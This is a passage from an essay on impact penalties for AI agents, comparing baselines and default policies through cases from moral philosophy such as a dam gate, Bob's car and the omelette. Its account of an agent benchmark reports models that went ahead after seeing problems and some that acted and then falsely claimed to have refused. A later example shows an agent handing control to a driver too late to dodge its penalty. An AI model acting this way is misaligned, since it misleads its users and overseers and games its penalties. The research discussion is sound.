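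The penalty for keeping still is easier to defend than it looks. Bennett imagines that Henry "sweats and strains" against muscular spasms to stay still while the dust settles. He expects us to regard this as doing harm, since Bill would have lived if Henry had been asleep. A robot whose motors are working against gravity is in much the same position. The exemption for tripping the detector is harder to accept. The encyclopedia describes a driver whose brakes have failed and who has to hold tight to a tree to stop a light vehicle from hitting a pedestrian. It treats this as a case where not killing takes physical effort, although the pedestrian would also have died if the driver had passed out.

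In another of Bennett's cases, staying still seems to do harm. A man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. She will suffocate if he stays still, but she can breathe if he makes any move. A robot that has come to rest on someone's chest stays there with or without power, so it incurs no penalty for staying under either definition of the null action. The stepwise baseline would have penalized it for sitting down. But if somebody switches the robot on when it is already there, neither inaction baseline gives it a reason to get up.

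Bennett thought that people mistake stillness for allowing because it takes work to construct a situation in which keeping still is almost the only way to bring something about. Such situations may be contrived for people, but they are ordinary for machines that fly, drive or hold up loads. A designer therefore has less reason to assume that a machine that keeps still only allows harm.

Quinn accepted that someone can kill without moving. Suppose you are on a train and see someone tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach some drowning people and save them. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, because the train is acting as your agent. He thinks you would not have killed them if you had let the train run for some other reason and would not have minded someone else stopping it. A car that keeps its speed at a red light resembles the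 first case, but a penalty that compares states of the world cannot make Quinn's distinction, which depends on why the agent let the machine keep running.

Foot's actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance even if he is at home asleep. His failure depends on his having a part in the play, not on how his body moves or whether he is exercising his agency. Similarly, houseplants die because their owner didn't water them, and they would have lived if she had. The same is true of any neighbour with a key and a watering can, but we blame the owner, or a neighbour who promised to water them. If the designer defines the null action physically, the plants die in both inaction baselines, so a robot that has taken over the watering incurs no penalty when they die. To count their death as a loss, the designer needs a reference in which somebody waters them.

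### Choosing a default policy

A default policy replaces the null action in the baseline with a standard of conduct. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road". In that baseline, the car rounds the bend without spilling the coffee, so the agent is penalized if it causes a spill. A default driver that braked for pedestrians would also deal with the red light, because the agent would be penalized for failing to brake but not for setting off. But a rule about roads does not apply to a warehouse robot, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that such a default is hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a safe policy for each task, which takes time and is not always possible.

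Experts can also overlook a case. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on legal culpability for AI systems, Waymo and Mobileye have documented that their driverless cars come to a safe stop after a collision. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition. A different design that pulled the car over after a collision led to a US recall of 950 vehicles. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but not when a pedestrian may be under the car.

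A weaker baseline policy would take less work, because the designer could use an older, more cautious controller whose record is known. But the new agent could then repeat the old controller's faults without penalty. If the old controller would have clipped the kerb at a particular bend, the new agent could clip it there too. Under an absolute measure, the new agent would even be penalised for missing the kerb.

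The default could instead be what a competent professional would do. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default action to whoever is asking the question. They compare it to choosing a control group for a drug trial. Their examples return to the cautious drug, which never kills, and the drastic one, which sometimes does. The expected harm is again the chance that the patient dies but would have lived under the default:

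| What happens | Default | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gives the cautious drug | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor gives nothing, although guidelines require the cautious drug | Cautious drug | 0.3 |
| A passer-by gives nothing | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor gives the drastic drug, as guidelines require | No treatment | 0.1 |
| A doctor gives the drastic drug, as guidelines require | Drastic drug | 0 |

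The doctor and the passer-by who give the patient nothing behave identically, and the patient's chances are the same in both cases. The doctor does harm only because the doctor's job sets a different default. Foot's example of the actor requires this distinction, which a physical null action cannot capture.

Beckers and colleagues object to results like the one in the last row. Suppose a doctor prescribes what the guidelines recommend and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but with the guidelines as the default there is no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be harmless, and that the harm from the drug itself should be measured against no treatment. This is a fair answer for someone investigating a single case afterwards, but the designer of a penalty has to choose the default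 beforehand. If the designer chooses the guidelines, an agent that follows them never incurs a penalty, even when the treatment harms patients.

The choice of reference can also favour whoever makes it. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than human doctors, but misses a tumour that surgeons could have removed. The patient's family compares the outcome with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so the comparison should include only outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. If a designer used the hospital's reference in a penalty, the system would not be penalised for any of its mistakes.

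Handing control to a person is another possible default. Beckers and colleagues describe a standard for driverless cars in which the car gives the driver 10 seconds to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car flashes its emergency lights, slows down and eventually stops. This is a reasonable default on an empty road, but it takes at least 10 seconds.

### Bob and the fence

Bob's car detects a stationary vehicle on the highway, which it will hit within 8 seconds, and steers into a safety fence. Beckers and colleagues give Bob's outcome a value of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he is injured at the fence, and 0 if he suffers worse injuries in the collision. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back.

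Whether the car harmed Bob then depends on the default utility. If he could expect to arrive unhurt, the default is 1 and the car harmed him. If a person heading for a collision can expect no better than a moderate injury, the default is 0.5 and the car did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues aim to show exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, not to settle the dispute.

An impact penalty turns the disagreement into one about conduct. The table gives the penalty for steering into the fence under a loss-only measure.

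| Default | Bob's outcome under the default | Penalty for the fence |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives straight on | 0 | 0 |
| The car alerts Bob, who swerves clear | 1 | 0.5β |
| The car alerts Bob, who reacts too late | 0 | 0 |
| The car has driven slowly enough all along to stop in time | 1 | 0.5β |

The manufacturer would choose driving straight on as the default, and Bob would choose an alert that he acts on in time. The last default also makes the car's earlier speed relevant, which a comparison that begins 8 seconds before the collision leaves out. An absolute measure with driving straight on as the default would penalize the car by 0.5β for sparing Bob the worse injuries.

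One weakness of handing over control as a default is that the agent can do it too late. Suppose Bob has only one chance in ten of swerving clear. Alerting him then gives him an expected outcome of 0.1, while steering into the fence gives him 0.5. But alerting him carries no penalty because it is the default, and steering into the fence carries an expected penalty of 0.05β. Unless the task reward covers Bob's injuries, the agent does best by giving him the wheel when it is very likely too late for him to swerve clear. The designer would have to specify how much warning makes a handover acceptable.

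### Crashes that somebody else causes

Under an inaction baseline, Bob's car would incur no penalty for hitting the stationary vehicle, because the car did not put that vehicle in its path. But responsibility-sensitive safety, Mobileye's formal model of careful driving, requires a driverless car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. If the default policy included this rule, a car would incur a penalty for failing to avoid a crash that another driver had set in motion.

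Standard 2846, from the engineering association IEEE (2022), has a narrower subject. It sets out the minimum assumptions a driverless car's safety model must make about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. For example, a car that must allow for sudden braking ahead has to leave a longer gap. These assumptions affect the car's forecasts, but they do not settle what the car should do for people whom someone else has endangered. The standard remains in force. A status report from IEEE (2026) lists an amendment that covers more scenarios and road users, and a 2025 guide to applying the standard.

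Another approach is to ask whether anyone could have avoided the crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a collision preventable if at least one admissible driving policy would have avoided it, regardless of who created the danger. Nobody can try every policy, so for a class of conflicts addressed by a United Nations regulation, the method replays the scene with one reference driver that can brake or change speed but cannot steer. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the crash was preventable; if it doesn't, steering might still have prevented the crash. So if braking could not have saved Bob, this test would not count his swerve in his favour.

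A penalty based on the full definition would resemble Kagan's test of whether a different reaction would have prevented the harm, and that test does not distinguish doing harm from allowing it. The test is more manageable here because it covers only collisions that involve the car itself.

### Agents that can stop at any time

Stopping can do damage even when an agent only books travel or manages files, although inaction looks like a safer reference for such an agent than for a car, which can run off the road. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Seven of the tested models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. Doing nothing would have been safe before the cancellation, but afterwards it leaves the user without a flight.

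Their test contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the instructions and records are in order and the agent should act. The other is the same task with a single change, such as a missing detail, a conflicting record or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

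Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, the latest from spring 2026. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. Models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action, but held back correctly on only 59.1% of the others. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something than when the task only called for a report. Some problems appeared only after the agent had started work, and in 74% of the failures on these, the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output and carried on.

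The results also distinguish between openly declining to act and simply not acting. In runs where the agent should have held back, it explicitly declined 59.9% of the time. In 17.8% of these runs, it took no harmful action but never said that it had stopped or why. It went ahead in 19.7%, and in the other 2.6% it went ahead and then claimed to have refused.

Liu and colleagues count a silent halt as a failure because it gives the user nothing to act on. An impact penalty with a no-op baseline would favour a silent halt over asking the user a question, because halting is the null action and receives no penalty, while asking changes the world slightly and, under an absolute measure, receives a small one. A designer who wants the agent to ask could make asking the baseline. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, similarly score an agent's actions by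 how far they depart from a conservative choice such as deferring.

### Fixing the default by contract

The hospital and the car manufacturer each had a reason to choose a convenient default. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes to prevent this by contract. In his scheme for insuring AI agents, every action that affects the outside world carries a toll:

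*c*(*a*) = ρ(*L*ₐ) − ρ(*L*ₐ₀)

Here *L*ₐ is the eventual loss if the agent takes action *a*, *L*ₐ₀ is the eventual loss if it takes the safe default *a*₀, and ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number for risk. The agent is penalized when the toll is positive but not rewarded when it is negative, as under a loss-only measure.

The safe default is the action that serves the same intention while committing the agent to the least in the outside world. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for someone to approve. The contract fixes these pairs in advance so that the operator cannot see the toll and then pick the default that makes it smallest. Suppose sending an email to one customer carries a risk of 5 and saving a draft carries none, so the toll is 5. If the operator could name "send it to every customer", with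 a risk of 20, as the default, the toll would be zero. Letting go of the steering wheel is a similarly risky default, because almost anything else the driver does looks harmless in comparison.

Each agent also has a budget for tolls. Before an action, the system makes a deliberately high estimate of the toll. If the estimate is more than the remaining budget, the system blocks the action, replaces it with the default, or refers it to a person.

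Chen's examples all involve tasks that can wait. If the email warns a tenant about a gas leak, leaving it in the drafts folder could be fatal. The penalty for sending it would be negative, so the agent would lose nothing by sending it, but it would also face no penalty for leaving it unsent. In a car at full speed, it is not obvious which action commits the agent to the least. The contract prevents the operator from changing the default to suit itself, but someone still has to find a good default.

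### The world without the agent

Another way to avoid the steering wheel problem is to compare outcomes with references that don't include an agent taking null actions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses two. The baseline value is how well things would go if nobody deployed the agent and people carried on as usual. The orthogonal value is how well things would go in a world whose course had nothing to do with what people want, for example one in which each successive state was random. The orthogonal value is usually far lower than the baseline value, because people have long shaped the world to suit their preferences.

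The two values provide a scale for bad outcomes. Suppose the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 10. If an agent breaks a vase and lowers the total to 99, the damage is only about 1% of the difference between the two values. If it lowers the total to 19, the damage is 90% of the difference.

This baseline protects houseplants better than a physical null action does. If the owner would have kept watering them without the robot, they are alive in the baseline, so the robot's neglect counts as a loss. On the winding road, a human would be driving or the car would be in the garage, so a crash is no longer the default. But the designer has to predict what people would have done without the machine, and this becomes harder as they come to rely on it, because after ten years of driverless taxis a passenger may never have learned to drive.

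## A reservoir gate left alone: bias towards the way things are

Unlike a car on a bend, which crashes if nobody steers it, a gate in a dam stays where it is when left alone. Suppose an agent is greasing the bearings of a gate that stands 40% open. The agent could also open the gate further or close it. Its impact penalty uses an absolute measure that adds β for every percentage point between the gate's setting and the baseline. As long as nobody else touches the gate, it is at 40% in all three common baselines, so moving it to either 50% or 30% results in a penalty of 10β.

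Suppose the agent's reward includes the harvest downstream, which improves by 2 for every extra percentage point the gate opens, up to 55%. With β below 2, the agent opens the gate to 55%. With β above 2, it leaves the gate at 40%, but it would also have left it at 25% if the last operator had stopped there, because the penalty makes whatever setting the agent finds score highest.

### The reversal test

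*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check judgements that favour the present level of something. Its example is a safe treatment that would raise human intelligence. Many people think the consequences would be bad on balance, and nearly all of them would also object to lowering intelligence. They must then believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. Most points on a curve are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level is best. Otherwise, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

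One study they cite asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with unreliable service, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose what they already had, and 5.8% chose the other group's reliable service.

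An engineer who opposes opening the gate should therefore say whether closing it would be better. If both would be worse, some fact about the valley should make 40% better than 39% or 41%. The penalty does not provide such a fact, since it would be the same for moving away from any other starting point.

A loss-only measure may not reduce this bias. Bostrom and Ord attribute part of it to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains. Most changes bring both, so people who overweight losses end up favouring no change. Suppose that opening the gate by ten points benefits the farms by 20 and harms a boatyard on the lake by 5, while closing it by ten does the reverse. A loss-only measure that tracks the farms and the boatyard separately penalises opening by 5β and closing by 20β, even though opening would leave the valley better off by 15.

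A penalty that treats all changes equally can also make an agent choose the more harmful of two changes. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The agent picks the reaction that produces the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release a greater mass of harmless oxygen. The penalty would also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

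### The double reversal test

In Bostrom and Ord's second test, a poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a permanent gene therapy raises people's intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the higher intelligence is welcome then, the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

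The same story works for the dam. Suppose flow equals the gate's setting, so it starts at 40. Silt then settles in the channel and cuts the flow by 10. The agent can restore it by opening the gate to 50%. Some years later a flood washes the silt away, and the flow will rise to 50 unless the agent closes the gate again. Suppose the farmers want the agent to open the gate when the silt arrives, and are happy to keep the extra water when it goes. An absolute measure of the flow gives these penalties:

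| Choice | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silt arrives: open the gate | 0 | 10β | 10β |
| Silt arrives: leave it | 10β | 0 | 0 |
| Silt goes: close the gate | 0 | 0 | 10β |
| Silt goes: leave it open | 10β | 10β | 0 |

No baseline favours both of the farmers' choices. The starting-state baseline favours opening the gate but then favours closing it again. The stepwise baseline discourages the agent from opening the gate, though it would favour keeping the extra water afterwards. The initial inaction baseline goes against both choices.

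Bostrom and Ord explain why the two halves of their story differ. People can think of the status quo as the present value of something, or as what will happen if nobody intervenes. The therapy preserves the first, and leaving the water alone preserves the second.

### A reservoir that is drying out

Designers can easily confuse these two meanings, because a starting-state baseline and an inaction baseline both seem to discourage an agent from interfering. The two baselines are the same only when nothing would change without the agent.

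Suppose the lake behind the dam holds 48 million cubic metres and supplies a town's drinking water. With the gate at 40%, 4 million cubic metres flow out each month. After years of drought, only 2 million flow in, so the lake will be empty in 24 months. Closing the gate to 20% would halve the outflow and keep the lake at its present level. The table shows the penalty after 24 months under an absolute measure that adds β for every million cubic metres of difference in the lake's volume. For the stepwise baseline, the program compares inaction rollouts that run to the same date.

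| What the agent does | Water left in the lake | Starting-state baseline | Either inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the gate at 40% | 0 | 48β | 0 |
| Closes it to 20% | 48 million | 0 | 48β |

The starting-state baseline protects the lake, while the inaction baselines protect the course events would take without the agent's intervention, which in this case ends with dry taps. Psychologists call the corresponding error in people omission bias, a preference for a harmful outcome that results from an omission over a less harmful one that results from an action. An agent with an inaction baseline can show this bias without favoring the current state.

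A loss-only measure would not penalize the agent for the water saved in the lake. But if it also tracked the farms, it would penalize the agent for the 2 million cubic metres they lose each month, or 48 million in all, without subtracting the same water held behind the dam. The starting-state baseline also has a problem here, because with less rain falling the agent can keep the lake at its old level or the river at its old flow, but not both.

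### Transition costs and uncertainty

Someone who fails the reversal test can still have good reasons to leave the gate at 40%, such as the cost of switching. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might do better with metric units but would have to pay to replace the old ones. They add that people easily exaggerate such costs, which arise only once, while the benefits continue.

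Suppose that opening the gate by ten points causes the valley a one-time loss of 30, because farmers have to move their pumps, and then a benefit of 2 a month, which offsets the loss after 15 months. With β at 3, the stepwise baseline applies a penalty of 30 once, matching the actual loss. The initial inaction baseline applies it again at every later step. If a step is a month, the agent will never open the gate, however long the benefit lasts. Transition costs therefore support a stepwise penalty better than one that repeats at every step.

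Uncertainty is a stronger reason. People in the valley have lived with the gate at 40% for years, but nobody knows whether 70% would flood the campsite or 10% would kill the fish. This risk grows with the size of the change in either direction, which gives some support to an absolute measure. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change could also bring unexpected gains, so uncertainty favours the status quo only when the expected losses are larger. They may well be larger in a river town, since one night of flooding can do more damage than a year of better irrigation can make up for. But the argument does not support an inaction baseline when the lake is drying out, because inaction would then lead to an empty lake, which nobody has lived with either.

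### Preferences already in the world

A third reason is that somebody may have chosen 40% deliberately. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue that because people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, a robot can learn what they want from the state in which it finds a place. In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have probably been walking around it on purpose, and the robot should do the same.

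Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It works out how likely people with each possible set of preferences would have been to leave the world in the state the robot found. This requires summing over all the histories that could have led to that state, which is feasible only in small gridworlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced this sum with trained models that simulate people's actions backwards in time. Their algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it.

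This argument answers the reversal test by explaining why the gate's setting is unlikely to be an accident. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar answer for parts of the body. The size of the human heart is probably near its best value, because evolution would have removed hearts that were much too large or too small. They also list ways this reasoning fails. A sweet tooth was useful when food was scarce but is harmful now, and an operator may likewise have chosen 40% in wetter years. Evolution also selects for offspring, not happiness, and the operator may similarly have worked for a power company that cared little about the farms.

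Shah and colleagues find the inaction baseline appealing because action is more likely than inaction to ruin what people have arranged, but here leaving the gate alone lets the lake dry up. Their method could do better than the baseline in this case because, as they note, a robot can also infer tasks it should perform from the starting state. If operators kept the lake full through earlier droughts by adjusting the gate, the full lake is evidence that somebody wants it full, and an agent that inferred this would close the gate.

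### Agents and settings

A designer can also decline to argue that 40% is the best setting. On this view, the penalty implies only that an agent sent to grease the bearings must not harm people by moving the gate. The reversal test is not an objection to this position, because Bostrom and Ord consider only whether consequences are good or bad. They grant that the two halves of their poison story may differ in what people do and what they allow.

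This is the best defence of an inaction baseline, but it covers only harm. If the agent closes the gate to save the town's water, then under a constraint on doing harm the farmers can object to losing their irrigation, but nobody can object to the water in the lake. A designer who relies on this defence should therefore use a loss-only measure, and needs another reason to penalise opening and closing the gate equally.

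### Six hundred patients

The defence assumes that people's belief in the distinction between doing and allowing harm is sound. Some philosophers think this belief is a side effect of where people place the reference point. Their evidence comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance of nobody dying and a two-thirds chance of all 600 dying. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although the outcomes were identical.

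The first description takes everyone being dead as the reference point, so each survivor is a gain, while the second takes everyone being alive, so each death is a loss. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than missing a gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used this result against the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In these terms, killing takes away a life the victim already had, whereas someone we fail to save misses a gain. If people's judgements depend on a reference point that wording can move, those judgements look unreliable.

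Frances Kamm replies with a case in which poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill anyone who has not had anti-venom. You are driving five healthy people to hospital to get it, and one healthy person is blocking the road. You will be too late unless you run that person over. Any of the six who died would lose a life they now have, yet it seems wrong to kill the one to save the five. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore seems to matter separately from the one between losses and missed gains.

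The baselines separate the two distinctions in the same way. Suppose a robot is driving, the five would have died without it, and its null action is to stop safely. A loss-only penalty charges β for each death:

| What the robot does | Starting-state baseline | Either inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Runs over one person and saves five | β | β |
| Stops, and the five die | 5β | 0 |

The starting-state baseline treats all six deaths as losses, so the robot runs the person over. With an inaction baseline, it stops, as Kamm thinks it should.

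Kamm also argues that wording cannot change which cases count as doing harm. She says the right reference point is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except when a harm is overdetermined. This is effectively an inaction baseline. Camilla Colombo objected in 2018 that Kamm's argument depends on first accepting a particular account of doing and allowing. Designers face the same difficulty when they define the null action. If a timer closes the gate every July and the agent switches the timer off for maintenance, one engineer may say that the agent left the gate alone and another that it kept the gate open.

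Colombo still thinks the judgements may be trustworthy in general, even if wording affects borderline cases. In 2024 she proposed treating the distinction as a heuristic for finding cases in which someone is especially responsible for a harm. She considers it reliable in standard cases and less so in unusual or underdescribed ones. This seems right for people, who can notice that a case is strange and think again. But a penalty applies the same formula to every case, so its designer has to find the strange ones in advance.

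Asking people to classify the agent's behaviour may not help the designer either. Cushman and two colleagues reported in 2008 that people's moral judgement of a behaviour affects whether they describe it as doing or allowing. Labels collected this way would partly reflect what respondents already thought was wrong.

### The paralysis argument

The distinction faces a different problem when an action has many unforeseeable consequences. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) start with a drive to the supermarket. The car slightly delays other traffic, including some people who will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so who is born. Those people will have some car accidents and prevent others. Over the centuries, one shopping trip may lead to thousands of deaths and save about as many lives.

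To show why the benefits do not cancel the harms, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice. You earn a dollar for rolling them, but a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. Most people who think doing harm is especially hard to justify would refuse to roll. If killing counts twice as much as saving, for instance, the roll has an expected value of ½ − ½ × 2 = −½ of a life. Driving to the shop is like rolling the dice many times. People will also die and survive in unforeseeable ways if you stay at home, but you will only have allowed it. On this view, you should therefore do as little as possible. This applies even to saving a child, because the child's descendants will affect far more people than the one you meant to help.

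MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and treat it as a reason to doubt the usual distinctions. They think the most promising way out is to devote one's life to improving the long-term future, because the expected benefits would then be large enough to weigh against the unforeseen harms, though few people would find that much more attractive than doing nothing.

The dice problem is inherent in an impact penalty with an inaction baseline. If the agent rolls, a loss-only measure imposes a penalty of β half the time and subtracts nothing for a life saved, so the expected penalty is β/2. An absolute measure imposes β on every roll. With a high β the agent never rolls, just as it never moves in the chaotic environments that Lindner and colleagues describe. They add that this matters most when the environment is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs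 for almost every task. If only an unusual action such as firing a weapon has such effects, the agent can do without it.

The parallel has limits. MacAskill and Mogensen's driver freezes because of harms that nobody can predict, whereas the machine freezes because it predicts too much. The absolute measure also penalizes harmless changes, while the driver worries only about harm. MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory a red herring, because chaotic systems often keep their large-scale order when their details change. Measuring only coarse features might therefore keep the machine from freezing, but Lindner and colleagues warn that even coarse features, such as the local weather, can differ.

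### Risks before the event

The parallel is closest in the remedies. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), Unruh grants for the sake of argument that sitting at home only allows harm. Her answer depends on each person's *ex ante* risk, the risk before anyone knows the outcome. The shopping trip will harm somebody, but for any particular person it is as likely to prevent a harm as to cause one. Unruh holds that when an action raises nobody's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. She defends this view further in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023).

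Lindner and colleagues suggest something similar for machines. The program would compare the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline, averaging over every disturbance the agent did not cause. This would replace the comparison of one actual future with one imagined future. In 2021 they knew of no working version. At the dam, greasing a bearing might move a storm from one valley to another in a single simulated future, but over thousands of simulations each valley would have about as many storms whether or not the agent greased the bearing, and the penalty would be close to zero. If the agent opened the gate while people were camping on the riverbed, their chance of drowning would rise in almost every simulation, and the penalty would be large.

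MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a reply based on *ex ante* risk and rejected it because of a case from Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance whose onboard AI will run over a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. Using it still seems wrong. For a machine, whether anyone's risk rises depends on when the program compares the risks. A comparison made before the ambulance enters service shows no increase in anyone's overall risk, but one made when a particular pedestrian is in the road shows that this person's risk of death is about to rise to nearly 1. To protect that pedestrian, a designer has to make the program repeat the comparison before every action.

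Comparing probabilities does not help the town beside the drying lake. If the agent closes the gate, the probability that the lake will be empty in two years falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. This is almost the largest change possible, and an absolute measure penalizes all of it.

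## Eggs for an omelette: intended effects and foreseen side effects

Saving a drying lake requires a large change to the world, and many smaller tasks require irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two robots. One has a vase on its shortest path across a room. The other has to break eggs to make an omelette. The designer wants to prevent the robot from breaking the vase, but not the eggs.

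A strict rule would not separate them. A robot that must never make its starting state unreachable will never cook an omelette, whatever the reward. Krakovna and colleagues instead rely on β to separate intended effects from unintended ones. If breaking either the vase or the eggs costs 10, walking round the vase costs 1 and the omelette earns 50, the scores are as follows, leaving out the reward for crossing the room, which is the same on both paths:

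| Choice | Task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through the vase | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Walk round the vase | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Make the omelette | 50 | −10 | 40 |
| Leave the eggs alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first robot spares the vase and the second breaks the eggs. Any penalty between 1 and 50 has the same result.

However, this sum has no term for intention. If a vase blocks the only way into the kitchen, the cook breaks it as well as the eggs, and scores 50 − 20 = 30. If there are no eggs in the house, and the cook can get some by smashing a neighbour's henhouse for a penalty of 10, it also scores 30. Breaking the vase is a by-product and smashing the henhouse is a means, but the robot accepts both. The first robot would also break its vase if the detour lowered its score by 11. β therefore restrains effects that a robot can avoid while losing little score, which in Krakovna's pair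 happen to be the unintended ones.

### The doctrine of double effect

Moral philosophers have a much older principle about intended and unintended effects. Under the doctrine of double effect, which scholars usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, which has four conditions:

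1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Michael Walzer argued that agents must also try to minimize the harm, even if this means accepting more risk or giving up some of the benefit.

The standard example is a pair of bomber pilots. In the version in McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), both are fighting in a just war and bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber chooses the facility only because the explosion will be large enough to demolish the hospital, and he wants the children's deaths to frighten the enemy into surrender. Under the doctrine,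 the tactical bomber may act if the military gain is large enough, but the terror bomber may not.

An impact penalty gives both pilots the same score because they leave the world in the same state. It roughly reproduces two parts of the doctrine. Weighing reward against penalty resembles the fourth condition, and the agent will give up some reward to reduce a harm, as Walzer requires. But the penalty includes nothing like the second or third condition.

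### Opposite uses of the same distinction

A designer could try to add those conditions by penalizing harm more heavily when it is a means. If the penalty for a breakage is 60 when it is a means and 10 when it is a side effect, the omelette scores 50 − 60 = −10, and the robot does not cook. Krakovna and colleagues want the reverse, a penalty that discourages unintended effects but not intended ones.

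The doctrine and the penalty guard against different dangers. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the designer endorses the goal. Somebody who asks for an omelette has accepted broken eggs, so the danger lies in effects that nobody thought about. The doctrine applies to agents with a good goal who may be tempted to do something terrible to achieve it. It also concerns grave harms such as killing, whereas an impact penalty covers any change, including harmless ones.

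The omelette example also uses "intended" to mean what the designer wants, while the doctrine uses it to mean what the agent aims at. These differ when the agent finds a means that the designer never considered. If somebody asks a robot for a quiet street and it poisons the neighbour's dog, the dog's death is part of the robot's plan, although its owner never agreed to it.

Krakovna's later term "task effect" is narrower than either sense, because it leaves out means such as opening the front door to go to the store.

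| Effect | Place in the agent's plan | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|
| The omelette | End | Keep it |
| The broken eggs | Means | Accept them |
| The open door | Means | Close it afterwards |
| Strangers coming in | Side effect | Prevent it |
| The broken vase | Side effect | Avoid it |

The eggs and the door play the same role in the agent's plan, but the designer wants the agent to reverse only one. Identifying everything the agent intended would therefore not be enough to determine which effects to leave in place.

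### Defining intention for a machine

Two groups of computer scientists have proposed definitions of intention that a program could apply. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this with a condition that we can write, leaving out their treatment of chance, as

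*E*[*U*(π)] ≤ *E*[*U*(π̂), with *Y* fixed as it would be under π]

Here π is the agent's plan, π̂ is an alternative plan, *E*[*U*] is expected utility and *Y* is a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if holding them all fixed would make some alternative plan at least as good as its actual plan, and holding only some of them fixed would not.

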